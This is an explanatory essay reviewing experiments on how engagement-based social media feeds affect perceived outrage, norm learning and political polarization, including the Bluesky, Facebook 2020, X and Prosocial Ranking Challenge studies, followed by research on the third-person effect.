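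Brady and colleagues compared how outraged social media users said they were with how outraged readers of their posts thought they were. Readers overestimated the users' outrage but judged their happiness more accurately. The overestimate was larger among readers who spent more time learning about politics on social media. The researchers ran the comparison three times and preregistered the second and third.

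The two ratings differ, and the design cannot fully separate the possible reasons. Suppose an observer gives an author 6 out of 7 for outrage and the author gives herself 4. She may have felt a 4, in which case the observer read too much into the tweet. Or she may have felt a 6 and reported a 4, because she had calmed down by the time the message arrived or because she didn't want a researcher to think she was a hothead. She may also have felt a 4 but made the tweet sound angrier because she had learned that angry tweets get shared, in which case the observer read its tone correctly but overestimated how outraged she was.

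The gap between authors' and observers' ratings was smaller for happiness than for outrage, so authors can't simply have played down all their feelings or used the scale more cautiously than observers did. But people may be more reluctant to admit to outrage than to happiness, so authors could still have under-reported their outrage.

People who follow politics on social media saw more outrage in the tweets than other observers did. Authors under-reporting their anger can't easily explain that difference, so something about the observers must matter. But the people who saw the most outrage weren't necessarily the worse judges. If authors did under-report their anger, those observers might have been closest to the truth. The finding still counts as overperception, but it is weaker evidence about what the authors actually felt.

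In two follow-up experiments, Brady and colleagues tested whether misread tweets lead to mistaken beliefs about whole groups. They built two artificial feeds, one from tweets whose outrage observers had greatly overestimated and one from tweets whose outrage they had overestimated only slightly. Compared with people who saw the second feed, those who saw the first thought the average user of the network was more outraged, and much of the influence on their judgement came from a few especially furious tweets. They also believed political groups disliked each other more and held more extreme views.

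Participants then rated how appropriate some new tweets would be on that network. The angrier feed narrowed the difference in ratings between outraged and neutral tweets, but people still rated the outraged ones less appropriate.

These experiments used random assignment, so the feeds caused the difference in beliefs. However, the participants' only evidence was a short feed from strangers, and they sensibly concluded that an angrier feed came from an angrier network. Dana also has colleagues and cousins who vote for the other party, and she might give them more weight than the flood joke.

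Mistaking ordinary posts for hostile ones adds to the distortion from a skewed sample. Suppose that in the invented group of 1,000, Dana misreads one ordinary post in ten this way. The share of posts that seem hostile rises from 24% to 31% in the chronological feed and from 38% to 44% in the ranked one, though 3% of the people still write all the posts that are actually hostile.

### Learning what is normal from a simulated feed

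Brady's team assembled the artificial feeds themselves. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* instead used ranking algorithms to choose the posts on a simulated social network, in four preregistered studies with 7,295 people. The algorithms gave weight to active engagement, which would include liking or sharing a post, and to passive engagement, such as looking at it.

The researchers tracked political posts that favoured the reader's own side, made moral claims or expressed emotion. The algorithms gave these posts a larger share of the feed than they would otherwise have had. Participants then overestimated how common such posts were, and this overestimate statistically accounted for some of their greater willingness to post similar things.

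The evidence that feeds changed people's beliefs is stronger than the evidence that those beliefs made them keener to post. The algorithms determined what people saw, and their beliefs changed with it. But nobody assigned beliefs at random, so people who overestimated the norm may have been keener to post for some other reason. People also only reported an intention to post, and did so on a mock network.

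The researchers also tried a bridging algorithm, one of the remedies that Larooij and Törnberg simulated. It reduced the partisan, moral and emotional material in feeds, but participants then underestimated how common some of that material was. This makes sense if people learn norms from the posts they see, because hiding posts, like promoting them, changes how common they seem.

One feed can cause both mistakes at once. Suppose an algorithm halves the exposure of the invented group's hostile posts, so that they account for 150 of every 1,120 views, or 13%. Dana would underestimate the share of the group's posts that are hostile (24%) and still overestimate the share of its people who are hostile (3%). Whether a feed is accurate therefore depends on whether it is supposed to represent posts or people.

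### The Bluesky experiment

A simulated network leaves out users' friends and real events such as an election. In 2024, Brady's team ran a larger test on Bluesky, a social network much like Twitter that lets outsiders design feeds for its users. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* reports that the team recruited 2,000 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans and were active on Bluesky. The team randomly assigned each person one of three feeds for eight weeks around the presidential election and surveyed them every week. It also analysed about 20 million posts.

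| Feed | How it ordered posts |
|---|---|
| Chronological | Newest first |
| Engagement-based | By how likely the user was to engage with them, judging from popular posts and what the user had engaged with before |
| Diversified extremity | As in the engagement-based feed, but political posts moved down if they were probably toxic or came from very frequent posters, and up if they were probably constructive |

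In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) asked participants to log in twice a day and to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week. Of the 2,000 people who enrolled, 1,834 opened their assigned feed at least once, and 1,475 completed enough of the study to be included in the analysis. Slightly more people dropped out with the chronological feed than with the others, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and including more participants under looser rules did not change the conclusions. *Nature* accepted the study plan before the experiment began.

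#### What the feeds contained

According to Northwestern University, the engagement-based feed contained about 37% more moral outrage than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it. Northwestern gives the same two figures for political posts, but Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) puts the rise in political posts after the election at 57.3%.

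These increases are relative, so their absolute size depends on the starting share. Nearly a quarter of posts on Bluesky included political language, and 6% were toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion. If the chronological feed had the same share of political posts as the platform, a 57.3% rise would take it from about 24% to about 38%. This happens to match the shift in the invented group, where the ranking doubled the exposure of hostile posts.

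The increase in outrage is also larger than the one on Twitter in early 2023, where ranking raised the share of political tweets expressing anger by about a fifth. The two aren't directly comparable, because readers judged the anger on Twitter while software did on Bluesky, and because Brady's team wrote their own ranking algorithm instead of testing a company's. They knew exactly how their algorithm worked, but they couldn't be sure that X's or Meta's would do the same. Outrage was also an exploratory measure, which the researchers added to their planned main tests.

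#### What people came to believe

Participants with the engagement-based feed gave higher estimates of how much their own network disliked the other party, especially after the election. Bluesky's users lean left, so these were mostly Democrats who thought the Democrats around them were more hostile to Republicans. If Dana had been in the study, the feed might have given her a harsher picture of her own side. That could still affect how she treats the other side, if she thinks everyone she respects despises them. But it is indirect evidence for the common fear that feeds make the other side look monstrous. In a larger experiment on three platforms during the same election, re-ranking feeds had no effect on how much support for political violence people perceived.

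According to Kellogg Insight, users of the engagement-based feed thought their network was less tolerant of toxic posts than it was. This surprised the researchers, who had expected people who saw more toxicity to think that others approved of it. Asked to rate how appropriate others would find such posts on a 100-point scale, these users answered about five points lower than users of the chronological feed, both before and after the election. Northwestern's press release quotes Brady as saying the opposite, but the study's figures agree with Kellogg Insight's account.

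Brady suggests that toxic posts often draw many objections, which readers see and take as a sign that the network disapproves. That would explain why the result differs from the 2023 experiments, in which an angrier feed made outrage seem more appropriate. Those participants were rating tweets in an artificial feed, whereas Bluesky users could see how a real network responded. Alternatively, users of the engagement-based feed may have assumed that other people shared their own views, since they also found toxic posts about four points less appropriate themselves.

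The weekly survey also asked what percentage of posts on Bluesky were toxic political content. In the weeks before the election, people with the chronological feed overestimated it by about 33 percentage points. People with the engagement-based feed were seeing more toxic posts, but their guesses were nearly four points lower and so slightly more accurate. After the election, the two groups' guesses did not differ reliably.

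This is evidence against ranking being the cause of most of the misperception. Ranking changed what people saw, but there was an error of about 33 points even without it, and the feed with more toxic posts did not increase that error. Differences in how much people post cannot fully explain the error either, because the question was about posts, not people. Participants may have misread ordinary posts as toxic or remembered the nasty ones better. They had probably also formed their expectations long before the study, perhaps on other platforms with ranked feeds, and eight weeks of a chronological feed may be too short to change them.

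Changing the feed had no detectable effect on participants' positions on abortion, immigration, gun control and three other issues. The groups differed by about one point or less on a 100-point scale. The evidence on feelings is less clear. One of the journal's referees wrote in a summary of a draft that the chronological feed had reduced both people's own animosity and the animosity they perceived.

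#### What people did

The engagement-based feed did not make people post, like or share more outrage or toxicity. Hardly anyone in the study engaged with toxic posts. Kellogg Insight describes a network in which small groups write the extreme posts and supply most of the reactions to them. An algorithm that treats those reactions as a sign of general interest will then show the posts to everyone else.

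So few people engaged with this material that the experiment could have missed sizeable changes, such as people becoming 50% more likely to engage with moralising posts. In reply to a referee, Brady, Doyle and colleagues calculated that for most kinds of post they could rule out drops in engagement of more than about 50 to 70%, and rises of more than about 100 to 175%. The result rules out a dramatic change within two months, but not the gradual learning that earlier studies found on Twitter.

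#### The redesigned feed

Brady, Doyle and colleagues intended the "diversified extremity" feed to better reflect the range of users on the platform, who are less extreme on average than its loudest accounts. A chronological feed represents posts fairly well, but it gives someone who posts fifty times a day fifty times as much space as someone who posts once.

The feed started from the engagement-based ranking and adjusted only the political posts. Other posts, such as those about cats or cooking, kept their original ranking. Anyone who posted more than five times in 24 hours counted as a "super poster", and their further posts became less likely to reach the top. The researchers based this threshold on the busiest 1% of users, and the count reset each day. Software also estimated how toxic and how constructive each political post was, and the algorithm lowered toxic posts and raised constructive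 ones.

The algorithm penalised toxic posts directly, so Kellogg Insight is only partly right to describe it as evening out the volume of different voices without any decision about content. The feed contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement-based one, but the researchers had designed it to do so, so this mainly confirms that it worked as planned.

Participants with the redesigned feed were more accurate than those with the engagement-based feed about how appropriate others found toxic posts. After the election, they also enjoyed Bluesky more. Both groups logged in about equally often, so there was no sign that the calmer feed drove people away, but the study required everyone to log in twice a day.

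The redesigned feed did not improve people's estimates of how common toxic, partisan or emotional posts were. Brady, Doyle and colleagues found no improvement even where it removed the most of this material. But the reduction was small even in those cases. Feeds with a lot removed differed from feeds with little removed by about 2.5 percentage points, which nobody could be expected to notice while scrolling. A much larger reduction might have improved the estimates.

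The redesigned feed showed slightly fewer constructive posts than the engagement-based feed, even though its formula promoted them. The researchers found two reasons. About one constructive post in ten also expressed moral outrage, for instance by setting out a sensible policy and then condemning the politicians who oppose it, and the engagement-based feed promoted these posts along with other outrage. The super posters also wrote more constructive posts than other people did, as well as more toxic ones, so showing fewer of their posts removed some constructive ones.

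### Misjudging opponents before there were feeds

In the summer of 1989, before social media feeds existed, psychologists at Stanford recruited 27 students from pro-choice campus groups and 25 from pro-life ones (Robinson, Keltner and colleagues, 1995, *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal*). The students read six short accounts of women who decided to have an abortion, including a rape victim, a high school student, and a woman worried about her career. They rated their sympathy for each woman, then estimated how typical pro-choice and pro-life students at Stanford would answer.

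Pro-choice students felt more sympathy than pro-life students, by 2.0 points on average. But pro-choice students thought the gap was 3.3 points, and pro-life students thought it was 3.7. Both groups, including the pro-life students themselves, expected pro-life students to be less sympathetic than they were. Pro-choice students also overestimated the sympathy of other pro-choice students. Thirty-five years later, Bluesky users may have made a similar mistake when they overestimated how much their own network disliked the other party.

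If anything, the comparison should have made the students' estimates look too low. They were guessing about typical partisans, while the real answers came from activists, who probably held stronger views than most. But some students may have taken "typical" to mean a textbook example rather than the average person, which would have pushed their guesses towards the extreme.

Robinson and colleagues' second study, about a racial attack in the Howard Beach neighbourhood of New York, included students who took neither side. These students also overestimated how far liberals and conservatives disagreed, particularly how extreme the conservatives were. People evidently don't need to be partisans to exaggerate a political divide. However, the researchers also saw a sign of naive realism, the conviction that one sees the world as it is, in the partisans' answers.

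The students could have got a skewed sample of their opponents from newspapers, television or campus protests. Ranked feeds therefore cannot be the only reason that people get their opponents wrong, and Dana could have formed much the same opinion of the other party from a newspaper's letters page. Feeds could still have made the problem worse, but the two studies can't be compared closely enough with modern surveys to tell whether people misjudge each other more now than they did in 1989.

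## Do feeds also change what people feel and believe about politics?

In the Bluesky experiment, eight weeks of a more outraged feed barely changed people's positions on political issues. Someone who has already formed her opinion of the other party through family, school and several elections will find little in one more nasty post that she didn't already believe. She may discount it, as people discount advertisements, or it may make her furious but be forgotten by dinner. And if her feelings about the other party are already near the bottom of the scale, a worse feed can't lower them much.

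Experiments that assign feeds at random can test whether attitudes change anyway, but the result depends on what the researchers vary. If they replace the ranking algorithm with a chronological feed, Dana sees less outrage, but she also sees different news and more of her cousin's holiday photographs, and has less reason to keep scrolling. If they move only the hostile posts, they learn the effect of those posts but little about the rest of the algorithm. If they pay her to leave the platform, she loses everything else on it along with the outrage, and she fills the time with some other activity.

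### The 2020 election experiments

During the 2020 US election, Meta worked with outside academics on experiments on Facebook and Instagram. According to Princeton's public affairs school (Princeton SPIA, 2023), the academics proposed the questions and had the final say over what they wrote. Meta could reject a design only if it was illegal, infeasible or a risk to privacy.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and less uncivil language and fewer slurs on Facebook. But the chronological feed did not significantly change affective polarization,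 how far apart people stood on issues, or what they knew about politics.

Two companion experiments on Facebook each changed one ingredient of the feed. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced what people saw from sources that shared their politics, and another team reduced reshared posts. Neither change affected political attitudes, as the Niskanen Center explains in *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

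These results are evidence against the idea that a ranked feed steadily makes people hate each other and a chronological one lets them recover. They are weaker evidence about outrage in particular, because Facebook's chronological feed differed in other ways too. It contained less incivility, which might have made people feel warmer towards the other party, but also more politics and more dubious news, which might have made them feel colder. These effects could have cancelled out and produced a null result.

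The survey questions may also have been too general. *What can we learn from the first studies of Facebook's and Instagram's roles in the US 2020 election?*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes an internal Facebook study with a larger sample, in which big changes to the algorithm made no difference to people's well-being or to how meaningful they found their time on the site. Facebook's researchers concluded that they should stop relying on general questions about sentiment and ask instead about specific experiences, such as whether a user had recently seen something upsetting. A person's overall warmth towards a party reflects decades of experience, so three months may be too short to shift it.

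### The dispute over Facebook's emergency changes

The chronological feed experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, with the election in the middle. Around that time, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking, which it called "break-glass" measures, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that these measures had changed the ranked feed used for comparison, and that the experiment's published paper had not reported them.

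Bagchi and colleagues used a dataset from Meta to count views of news links on Facebook over the year around the experiment. After the election, the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24%. Guess and colleagues had found 41% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argued that the emergency measures might account for a considerable part of that gap.

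The emergency measures may explain almost half of the gap between the feeds. If the chronological feed contained 100 untrustworthy posts, the ranked feed contained 59. If the measures had removed 24% of the untrustworthy posts from the ranked feed, it would have contained about 78 without them (59 ÷ 0.76), and the gap would have been 22% instead of 41%. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and about 40 of the experiment's 90 days came before the election.

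Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. That partly addresses the complaint, but it doesn't mention that the ranking changed during the experiment. The argument later spread to Meta's part in the project. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, which answers two members of the research team, objects that companies have their own interests in such collaborations, especially when they later present the findings as a guide to policy.

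The objection applies less directly to attitudes, because Bagchi and colleagues measured what people saw, not what they felt. Still, participants with the ranked feed had a cleaner version than Facebook normally served for more than half of the experiment, so the null result may not hold for the ordinary feed. It may not hold for today's feeds either. Kevin Munger, a political scientist, points out in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that the experiment took place before pressure from TikTok led Instagram to adopt a much more heavily algorithmic feed in the summer of 2021.

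### Leaving Facebook altogether

Experiments in which people give up the platform have found somewhat more change. Gauthier and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. Deactivating it before the 2020 election appeared to lower support for Donald Trump, but the effect did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Tech Policy Press describes another study in which a month away from Facebook changed the experiences people reported but not their attitudes about others.

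Such experiments test the effect of Facebook as a whole. Someone who leaves loses the ranking, the hostile posts, the news links and the neighbourhood group at once, so a change in their politics could come from losing any of these or from how they spent the free time.

### Moving only the hostile posts

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) found a way to change people's exposure to one kind of post without the platform's help. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* appeared in *Science* in 2025. In July and August 2024, they recruited American Democrats and Republicans who used X, and 1,256 of them finished the study. Each installed a browser extension that could reorder their For You feed before they saw it.

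A language model checked every political post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. This standard is demanding enough that the flood joke might not have met it, though the joke plainly expresses animosity. Hostile posts still made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

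The extension changed nothing for the first three days. It spent the next seven pushing hostile posts far down the feed for some people, who saw 91% fewer of them than a control group. In a parallel experiment, it added hostile posts that suited the reader's politics, taken from other participants' feeds, and exposure rose by 23%.

The day after, participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare these differences to about three years' rise in affective polarization in the United States. The comparison is fair, but it makes the change sound bigger than it would feel, because the national average moves by less than a degree a year. Dana gave the other party 25 degrees, and a 2-degree rise would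 take her to 27.

Both estimates are also imprecise. For the people who saw fewer hostile posts, the 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Oddly, removing nine-tenths of the hostile posts had about as large an effect as adding a quarter more. The added posts may have been unusually potent because the researchers had picked them to match each reader's politics, or the true effects may differ more than the two averages suggest.

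The effect on emotions was larger but apparently did not last. In short surveys placed within the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about five points lower on a 100-point scale and their sadness nearly four points lower. Adding hostile posts raised anger by five points and sadness by about four. After the experiment, the groups gave similar answers when asked how often social media had made them feel angry or sad during the week. The slight change in their view of the other party, however, lasted at least until the next day.

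Few participants realized what the extension had done. When the researchers asked whether it had affected their time on X, 74% said they had noticed nothing, and others guessed at changes that the researchers hadn't made. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that "basically you can't notice anything in terms of the reranking". This makes the result more believable, since people who don't know the purpose of an experiment can't adjust their answers to suit it. The survey did not ask whether participants had noticed a change in themselves.

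Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones, an incidental finding that complicates the usual account of why outrage rises. The reordering of feeds also had no significant effect on how much people used X or how much they liked and reposted posts.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues tested the feed that X itself offered in the summer of 2023, whereas Piccardi's team designed its own changes. At the time, X users could choose between the ranked For You tab and a chronological one. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, asked which tab each person already used, and paid them to use a randomly assigned tab for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

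About three-quarters of participants had been using the ranked feed before the experiment. Some of them had to switch it off, and some users of the chronological feed had to switch the ranked feed on. Most earlier experiments had tested only the effect of switching it off.

Switching it on moved some opinions to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who changed to the ranked one were:

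- 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration, inflation and crime
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable
- 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine

They were 0.12 standard deviations further to the right on an index of all these policy and news questions. Affective polarization and party identification did not change.

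Switching the algorithm off did not produce the opposite change. People who gave up the ranked feed held much the same opinions as those who kept it. The difference was 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. A lack of data doesn't explain this result, since the comparison included three times as many people as the one for switching the algorithm on.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people keep following the accounts the algorithm led them to. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed showed users more posts by political activists and less than half as many by news organisations. It also raised the share of conservative posts more than that of liberal ones. Participants who switched the ranking on began to follow more conservative accounts, especially those of activists. Once someone follows an account, its posts appear in the chronological feed too,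 so switching the ranking off doesn't remove them.

Suppose Dana's ranked feed shows her a furious columnist she has never heard of, and she follows him. A month later she reads about engagement-based ranking and switches to a newest-first feed. His posts still appear because she follows him, and if he posts thirty times a day, she may see more of them than before.

The data fit this explanation. The researchers compared the chronological feeds that participants had, or would have had, at the end of the experiment. These feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts for people who had switched the ranking on than for those who had not. However, the feed data come from fewer than 600 people who ran a browser extension, and the researchers did not assign participants to follow particular accounts. People who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed may also differ from those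 who had kept X's default, perhaps because they like more control over what they read. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but this adjustment can't rule out differences in temperament.

If the explanation is right, the null result in the 2020 experiments would show that removing a ranked feed does not quickly undo its effects, and would leave open how large those effects were. Facebook's users had spent years with the ranking before researchers took it away for three months, and they kept the same friends, pages and groups. Nobody has yet tested the explanation by switching the ranking on for people who are new to Facebook.

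The opinions that changed were mostly not feelings of outrage. A calm post about inflation could change someone's priorities just as an angry one could, and the study didn't separate the two.

### Five redesigned feeds

For the longest of these experiments, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) held a competition in which researchers submitted ranking algorithms that might improve how people treat one another. They tested three of the entries and two other algorithms they chose on 9,386 American users of Facebook, X and Reddit, from September 2024 to February 2025. A browser extension reordered, added or replaced posts on all three sites, while a control group kept the normal feeds.

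The researchers measured affective polarization with an index that combined how warmly people felt towards each party with how comfortable they would be having friends in it. The numbers in this table are in standard deviations, and a negative number means less polarization.

| Algorithm | What it did | Change in polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 |
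| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults, attacks and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied expectations, such as a Democrat taking a conservative position | −0.020 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets with varied politics | −0.044 |
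| All five together | | −0.027 |

Only the results for the second algorithm and Add News, and the combined figure, differed significantly from zero. The second algorithm both lowered outrage and raised kindness, but Stray and colleagues note that its result was too close to that of the version that only raised kindness to tell the two apart statistically. The results therefore don't show that lowering outrage matters more than raising kindness. Add News is harder still to explain, because it reduced polarization even though it failed to teach people about current events, as its designers intended it to.

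The combined effect is tiny. On the warmth scale, the gap between people's feelings about the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees from an average of about 40, a change that on its own falls just short of statistical significance. Stray and colleagues call this similar to the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi's team found. But Piccardi's figure is for warmth towards the other party, while part of the narrowing here came from people cooling towards their own. Warmth towards the other party rose too little to distinguish from chance.

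The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other side, support for partisan violence or perceptions of the other side's support for it. Trust in other people in general rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Because the researchers tested ten main outcomes, they could expect an occasional false positive, and the polarization result would not remain statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. The result is more credible because they had planned the combined analysis in advance and all five estimates are in the same direction.

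The experiment probably understates what such algorithms could do, because the extension worked only on desktop computers, where participants spent an average of about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites. On their phones, they still saw the ordinary feeds.

### Ranking and the accuracy of beliefs

In *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024) tested whether the ranking of posts affects people's factual beliefs, not just their feelings about parties. They presented a further version in 2026. They ran the experiment in 2023 on a miniature platform with about 1,500 people.

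First, 497 participants voted up or down on short arguments about six topics. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. The other three were forecasts that nobody could yet check, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. Then 995 new participants stated their own belief about each topic, read a feed of three of the arguments, and stated their belief again. The researchers varied how they chose the three arguments.

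One feed used a simple version of what large platforms do, showing liberals and conservatives the arguments that their own side had upvoted most. Its readers upvoted posts the most and found them the most insightful. On average across the topics, they also ended up agreeing less on matters of opinion and making less accurate forecasts than readers of the other feeds.

The alternative feeds did not work quite as their designers had hoped. A bridging feed, built from arguments that both sides liked, produced more agreement than the personalised feed but less than a random selection of three arguments. A feed of the posts with the most votes, up or down, did better on forecasting accuracy than a feed designed for it, even though readers found its posts the least civil and the most emotional. Unpleasant posts did not make people worse at forecasting in this experiment. The harm seems to have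 come from showing people only what their own side approved of.

The findings about accuracy depend on three forecasts. If July 2023 had been slightly cooler, a feed that persuaded people to expect a record would have counted as misleading. Burton and colleagues also compared groups of 100 people, which makes small individual changes look more dependable than they are. The results varied widely by topic. Lorenz-Spreen says in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's account of the work that the team deliberately studied highly simplified algorithms as a first step.

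### Why the results differ

This table compares the field experiments. It leaves out Burton's experiment, which did not use a real platform or measure feelings about parties.

| What researchers changed | Time with the changed feed | Feelings about parties | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020: ranked feed replaced by chronological | 3 months | No significant change | No significant change in issue polarization or political knowledge |
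| X, 2023: ranking switched on | 7 weeks | No change | Opinions 0.12 standard deviations to the right |
| X, 2023: ranking switched off | 7 weeks | No change | No significant change in opinions |
| X, 2024: hostile posts moved down | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party | Anger 5 points lower while scrolling |
| X, 2024: hostile posts added | 7 days | 2.5 degrees colder to the other party | Anger 5 points higher while scrolling |
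| Facebook, X and Reddit, 2024–25: five redesigned feeds | 3 to 4 months by the last survey | Gap between parties 0.03 standard deviations (1.5 degrees) smaller | No significant change in empathy, well-being, news knowledge or support for violence |

How much each study changed what people saw explains some of the pattern. Piccardi's participants spent an average of 44 minutes a day on X, and the extension hid nine in ten of the hostile posts they would have seen. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, people spent about a fifth as long on the altered feeds, and most of the algorithms did not specifically target hostile posts, so one would expect a smaller effect.

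Dose can't fully explain the different results, though. In Milli's audit of Twitter in early 2023, ranking raised the share of political tweets that were hostile to an out-group by about a fifth. That is close to the 23% increase in Piccardi's experiment, which made people feel 2.5 degrees colder toward the other party. Yet later in 2023, when Gauthier and colleagues switched the ranking on for seven weeks, people's feelings about the parties didn't change. Perhaps Piccardi's true effect is closer to the bottom of its estimated range, at a fraction of a degree. Timing may also have mattered. Piccardi's team ran its experiment in the summer of 2024, when a gunman wounded Trump and Joe Biden left the presidential race, while Gauthier's ran its experiment more than a year before the election.

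The effect may also fade. Readers in Milli's audit felt worse about the other side seconds after reading a ranked tweet, and Piccardi's participants felt colder toward it the day after a week of hostile posts. No one has shown that such reactions add up over months. Walter Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* notes that it remains unknown whether Piccardi's effects last. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found a difference after several months, but participants were still using the altered feeds, so the result doesn't show whether the difference would last after they stopped.

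The kind of attitude matters too, because a feed can more easily influence an opinion that is still forming. Most Americans settled long ago which party they dislike, but in the summer of 2023 many would still have been making up their minds about the investigations into Trump. This would explain how Gauthier's participants could change their views on the news without changing their feelings about the people who disagreed with them.

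Results from one platform also may not carry over to another. In a commentary on Piccardi's work, which Beckwith quotes, Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker write that "what is true of Facebook might not be true of TikTok". None of the field experiments here tested TikTok or YouTube, where most of what people see is video. Each experiment also changed the feeds of only a few thousand people, while everyone else's stayed the same. If a platform moved hostile posts lower in all its users' feeds, politicians and columnists might write fewer of them, and the effect could be larger than any of these figures. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect, but testing this would require a platform's cooperation.

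### What an average hides

An average change of two degrees could mean that everybody warmed by two degrees, that one person in ten warmed by twenty and nobody else moved, or that six in ten warmed by ten while the other four cooled by ten. These cases are hard to tell apart in the experiments because each person had only one feed. Similarly, a null result may come from opposite effects that cancel out.

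Researchers can at least compare subgroups. Piccardi and colleagues found no sign that hostile posts affected Democrats and Republicans differently. But in Gauthier's experiment, the shift to the right came from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the new algorithms made no difference on average to how well people could tell true headlines from false ones, but scores fell by 0.15 standard deviations among participants who weren't Democrats and rose slightly among Democrats. This difference comes from one of two dozen such comparisons, so it may be a fluke.

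Splitting people by party still gives only an average for each party. Dana may have reacted more strongly than her party's average, or not at all.

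## Do people think feeds affect others more than themselves?

The field experiments can't show whether Dana's feed changed her, but she thinks rage bait works on other people and not on her. Most people seem to think the same about media in general.

W. Phillips Davison described this third-person perception in his 1983 paper *The Third-Person Effect in Communication*. He imagined a voter who decides during a campaign that all the "widely publicized nonsense" has left her own views alone but has probably swayed other people. Davison proposed that people sometimes act on this perception, so a message can have consequences because people expect it to sway others, whether or not it does.

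His evidence came from a few small experiments and old opinion polls. *The Third Person Effect*, a blog post that quotes his article, describes a 1945 poll in which nearly four in five respondents said the mass killing of Jews in Europe had not changed their attitudes towards Jews in the United States. Yet over half expected other people's attitudes to change, for better or worse. These answers don't strictly conflict, because if one person in five did change, some other people's attitudes had changed. Later researchers made the comparison cleaner by asking people to rate themselves and others on the same scale.

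### How large the gap is, and when it reverses

In a typical survey, people rate how much a message influences them and how much it influences others, and the researcher subtracts the first rating from the second. Ye Sun and colleagues pooled 372 results of this kind in 2008. *The first-person effect. A reconsideration of two meta-analyses* (Moser, Paul and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the ones that concerned advertising. The table gives the average gaps in standard deviations, and a positive number means people thought others were more affected.

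| Kind of message | All media, 2008 | Advertising only, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Undesirable to be swayed by | +0.86 | +0.83 |
| Ambiguous | +0.65 | +0.53 |
| Desirable to be swayed by | −0.17 | −0.47 |

The gap in the first row, 0.86, is large. If ratings followed a bell curve, the average rating for others would be higher than about 80% of the ratings people gave themselves.

The last row suggests that the gap reverses when people would be proud to be influenced, for instance by an advertisement urging parents to spend more time with their children. In the 2008 figures, this reversal was small enough to be due to chance. Moser and colleagues think mixing different media had hidden it. Someone who dislikes rap may say a rap song against violence has little influence on them, even if they agree with its message, whereas an advertisement is plainly meant to persuade.

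Their larger figure comes from only seven results. They also reanalysed the data on public service announcements from a second meta-analysis, which had found an average gap of −0.09, and got −0.16 after leaving out studies they considered unsuitable. They objected, for example, that people who don't drink can't sensibly say how much a drink-driving campaign influences them. The reversal is probably real, but its size depends on which studies are included.

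People can be either embarrassed or proud to be influenced by the same outraged post. Dana would hate to think that a provocateur had wound her up, but she might be proud that the plight of the flood victims had moved her. Whether she admits that the post influenced her could therefore depend on how a survey describes it.

The gap between how much people think they are affected and how much they think others are also tends to be wider when the others are more distant from them. *Rethinking the Target Corollary* (Meirick, 2005) found that people thought cigarette advertisements affected the public more than their friends. But how distant people said they felt from a group was generally a poor predictor of how much they thought the advertisements affected it. They may have rated the public as more affected because they pictured people who see more cigarette advertisements or are more inclined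 to smoke.

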